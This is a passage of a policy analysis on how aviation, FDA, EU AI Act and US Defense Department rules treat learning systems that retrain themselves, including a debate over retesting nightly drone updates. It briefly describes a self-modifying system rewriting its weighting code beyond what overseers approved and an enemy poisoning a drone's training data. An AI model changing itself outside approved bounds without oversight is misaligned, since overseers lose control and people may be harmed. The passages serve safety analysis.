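Under the original timetable, these duties apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to those inside regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028, so an assessor should check which dates are in force.

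### US weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets one rule for testing changes and another for approving them. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive covers both types of weapon, but not cyberspace capabilities or unarmed vehicles.

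The testing rule applies to "any further changes" after a weapon's initial operational tests. Testers must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features, and should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They must also look for new operating states (a drone's states might include searching, tracking and returning to base) and run additional tests on each new or revised state. If a change affects how the weapon moves between states, the Pentagon's director of operational testing may require new tests of the whole system.

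The approval rule covers fewer weapons. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before operational use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised defences against threats such as incoming missiles. An approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ", putting it outside the scope of the earlier approval.

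Before fielding, the officials must verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that lawyers have reviewed it. They must also verify that changes in its environment, data and use are monitored, and that people can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing.

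Weapons approval has no exact equivalent of an FDA plan. A developer could ask the officials to approve a weapon together with a range of later changes, but each change would still need tests.

Some changes that a system makes to itself may never reach these officials. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission but reportedly leave the final decision to attack to an operator. If a military intends to use such a weapon only with an operator making that decision, it can treat the weapon as semi-autonomous, so the weapon's software could change a great deal without a senior review.

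The rules are also changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell on September 3, so anyone assessing a weapon should check whether a newer version has replaced the 2023 directive.

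The short deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego, who questioned in a letter to the defense secretary whether the department had sufficiently analyzed how changes to the directive could put US troops at risk (Gallego, 2026). Outsiders have trouble judging this because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the review process, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) had already asked for transparent reviews and limits on waivers.

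Congress may put some requirements into law. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate's armed services committee approved a defence bill in June with largely similar language, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but only Congress could change requirements set in statute.

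### One system under four sets of rules

Suppose a system collects new examples every day. Each night it writes the code that sets their weights and retrains its model, and in the morning it starts using the new model. It could be part of a flight controller, a scan detector or a drone that identifies vehicles.

For the first six months, the system stays within a range that its developer declared before approval. Old examples have a weight of 1, and the code gives all of the day's new examples the same weight, between 0.5 and 2. Then one night the system writes a formula that gives each new example a separate weight, based on the previous model's confidence on that example. Easy examples get 2 and difficult ones get 0.5.

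Every weight is still within the declared range of 0.5 to 2. But easy and difficult examples from the same day used to count equally, and now an easy one counts four times as much. This could make the scan detector worse at finding faint tumours.

| Rules | Changes within the declared range | The new formula |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | No standard route if the aircraft learns in service; if people install each version, each is a design change | Still no standard route, and harder to justify |
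| US medical devices | No new submission if the FDA accepted a plan covering them and each version passes its tests | Outside a plan for one shared weight; needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| EU AI Act | No new assessment if the provider described them in advance | Needs a new assessment if it affects compliance or the intended purpose |
| US weapons | Tests for each change; no new senior review while the weapon stays within its approved scope | Tests, and a new senior review if the algorithms differ enough to leave that scope |

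The rules are fairly clear about the first six months, at least outside aviation. Whether the new formula needs approval is harder to decide, partly because it depends on what the developer declared. If the developer declared only "weights from 0.5 to 2", they can argue that the new formula complies. Declaring "one weight from 0.5 to 2, shared by all of the day's examples" would rule it out. The developer should therefore declare the form of the code as well as its permitted values.

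The EU's test can be hard to apply in advance, because whether an unplanned change is substantial depends partly on whether it affects compliance, and the provider may not know that until it has tested the new model. The FDA's ordinary test is easier, because any change that *could* significantly affect safety or effectiveness meets it. A formula that might make the detector miss more tumours seems to meet that test before anyone has trained a model with it.

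The directive doesn't define "system algorithms" or specify how different they must be to require new approval. The weighting code might run on a computer at a base and never on the drone. The model that does run on the drone could have the same structure as before, with new parameters. One official could reasonably call that the same algorithm and another a new one. The testing rule applies either way, because the drone's software has changed.

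If the drone's manufacturer runs the retraining on its own servers, the White House memorandum also applies. It requires the government to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum doesn't define a material modification either.

It may also be unclear who made the change. Under the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If the system modifies itself on the hospital's computers, using the hospital's scans, the two parties could dispute whether the provider's design or the hospital's data caused the change. Their contract should settle who is responsible for such changes before the system first runs.

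Declaring in advance that the system may use any formula that passes a stated set of tests seems unlikely to avoid these problems. The FDA's guidance recommends that planned changes be specific. The approach also fits badly with the AI Act, because a formula that nobody has thought of is hard to call "pre-determined". A plan would be more convincing if it defined a limited class of formulas and included a proof that covers all of them.

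All these rules also depend on somebody noticing the change. If the system writes the formula at 3 a.m. and starts using the new model at 6, the detector may process hundreds of scans before anyone asks whether the change needs approval. The fixed core should therefore reject any code outside the declared form and keep the previous model running until a person decides.

### The dispute over retesting

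Jason Nunes, a US Army captain, argues in AFCEA's *DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning* that the Pentagon should drop its testing requirement. Machine learning improves software through many small modifications, so he argues that testing each one takes away its main advantage, speed. He adds that the requirement occupies scarce programmers and puts the United States at a disadvantage against China.

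Nunes overstates the burden somewhat. The directive requires "appropriate" testing and encourages automation. It also doesn't apply to cyberspace capabilities, although Nunes includes cyber defence among the systems it slows down. But it covers any change, so a drone that learns every night needs some testing each time.

A stronger version of this argument is that keeping the old software is dangerous too. Suppose a drone classifies 100 vehicles a day and now gets two wrong because the enemy has begun using new decoys. Tonight's update would cut that to one error every two days. If testing takes ten days, waiting for it would result in 15 extra errors, some of which could kill people.

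The update might also be faulty. Suppose a faulty update would get 30 vehicles a day wrong, or 28 more than the present version, and that testing would certainly catch it. If people need d days to notice the fault in use, installing the update immediately leads to fewer errors on average when the chance that it is faulty is below

15 / (15 + 28d)

This is about 21% with d = 2 and about 5% with d = 10. So if most updates are good and people notice the bad ones quickly, skipping the test can save lives. A rule that every change must be tested isn't cautious if it keeps a failing weapon in use, so anyone who wants such a rule should have to answer this argument.

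The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that US policy doesn't require a human in the loop for weapons. It requires human judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and a person can exercise that judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The policy therefore doesn't support Nunes's argument that learning systems can safely skip the tests because a human must order any use of force.

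A commander who makes this decision has to know how the weapon behaves, and that knowledge comes largely from testing. If the drone rewrote its code overnight, the commander knows only how the previous version behaved. Dropping the tests would therefore weaken the human safeguard that Nunes relies on. Even having a person approve each attack may not be enough. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

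The calculation above also assumes that no one is trying to corrupt the update, but a weapon learns partly from what its enemy shows it. An enemy could paint its own vehicles like ambulances for a month, until the drone learns that ambulances are targets, and then wait for it to attack a real one. Gallego similarly warns that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident, because the United States could then lose access to foreign bases. A faulty update also affects every drone that installs it on the same night, and rolling it back can't undo any deaths it has caused.

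This reply seems stronger for weapons that select their own targets, at least while nobody knows how often updates are faulty. The case for skipping tests is better where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, as in software that predicts when a truck needs maintenance.

Still, much of the dispute is about facts that people could measure, such as how long adequate testing takes. Fifty simulators could run 3,000 one-minute trials in an hour, so the tests would finish overnight. If the delay were one day instead of ten, waiting would lead to 1.5 errors, and skipping the test would be justified only if the update were less than 2.6% likely to be faulty, even if people noticed faults within two days. Evidence that fast simulated tests catch nearly all the faults that slow field trials catch ought to satisfy Nunes's side, since their main objection is to the delay. If simulations miss the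 important faults, that objection still applies.

Supporters of retesting should want to know how often updates are faulty. The Pentagon could let a drone learn every night for a year without using the new versions in combat, then put every version through full testing. If many failed, that would be a strong argument for keeping the retesting rule. If none of the 365 failed, the result would be encouraging, but it would only support a failure rate below about 0.8% per update at 95% confidence, assuming the updates were independent. At a rate of 0.8%, there would still be a 95% chance of at least one faulty update in the following year.

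A year without problems might justify lighter tests, but it wouldn't justify sending untested changes into combat. Before allowing that, supporters of retesting could reasonably ask for proof that no permitted change can make the drone attack outside the area and time a commander has set, with those limits enforced by a monitor that the drone can't alter. Nightly changes could still affect which vehicles the drone attacks inside that area, so if civilians might be there, somebody would still have to test how well each new version distinguishes ambulances from tanks.
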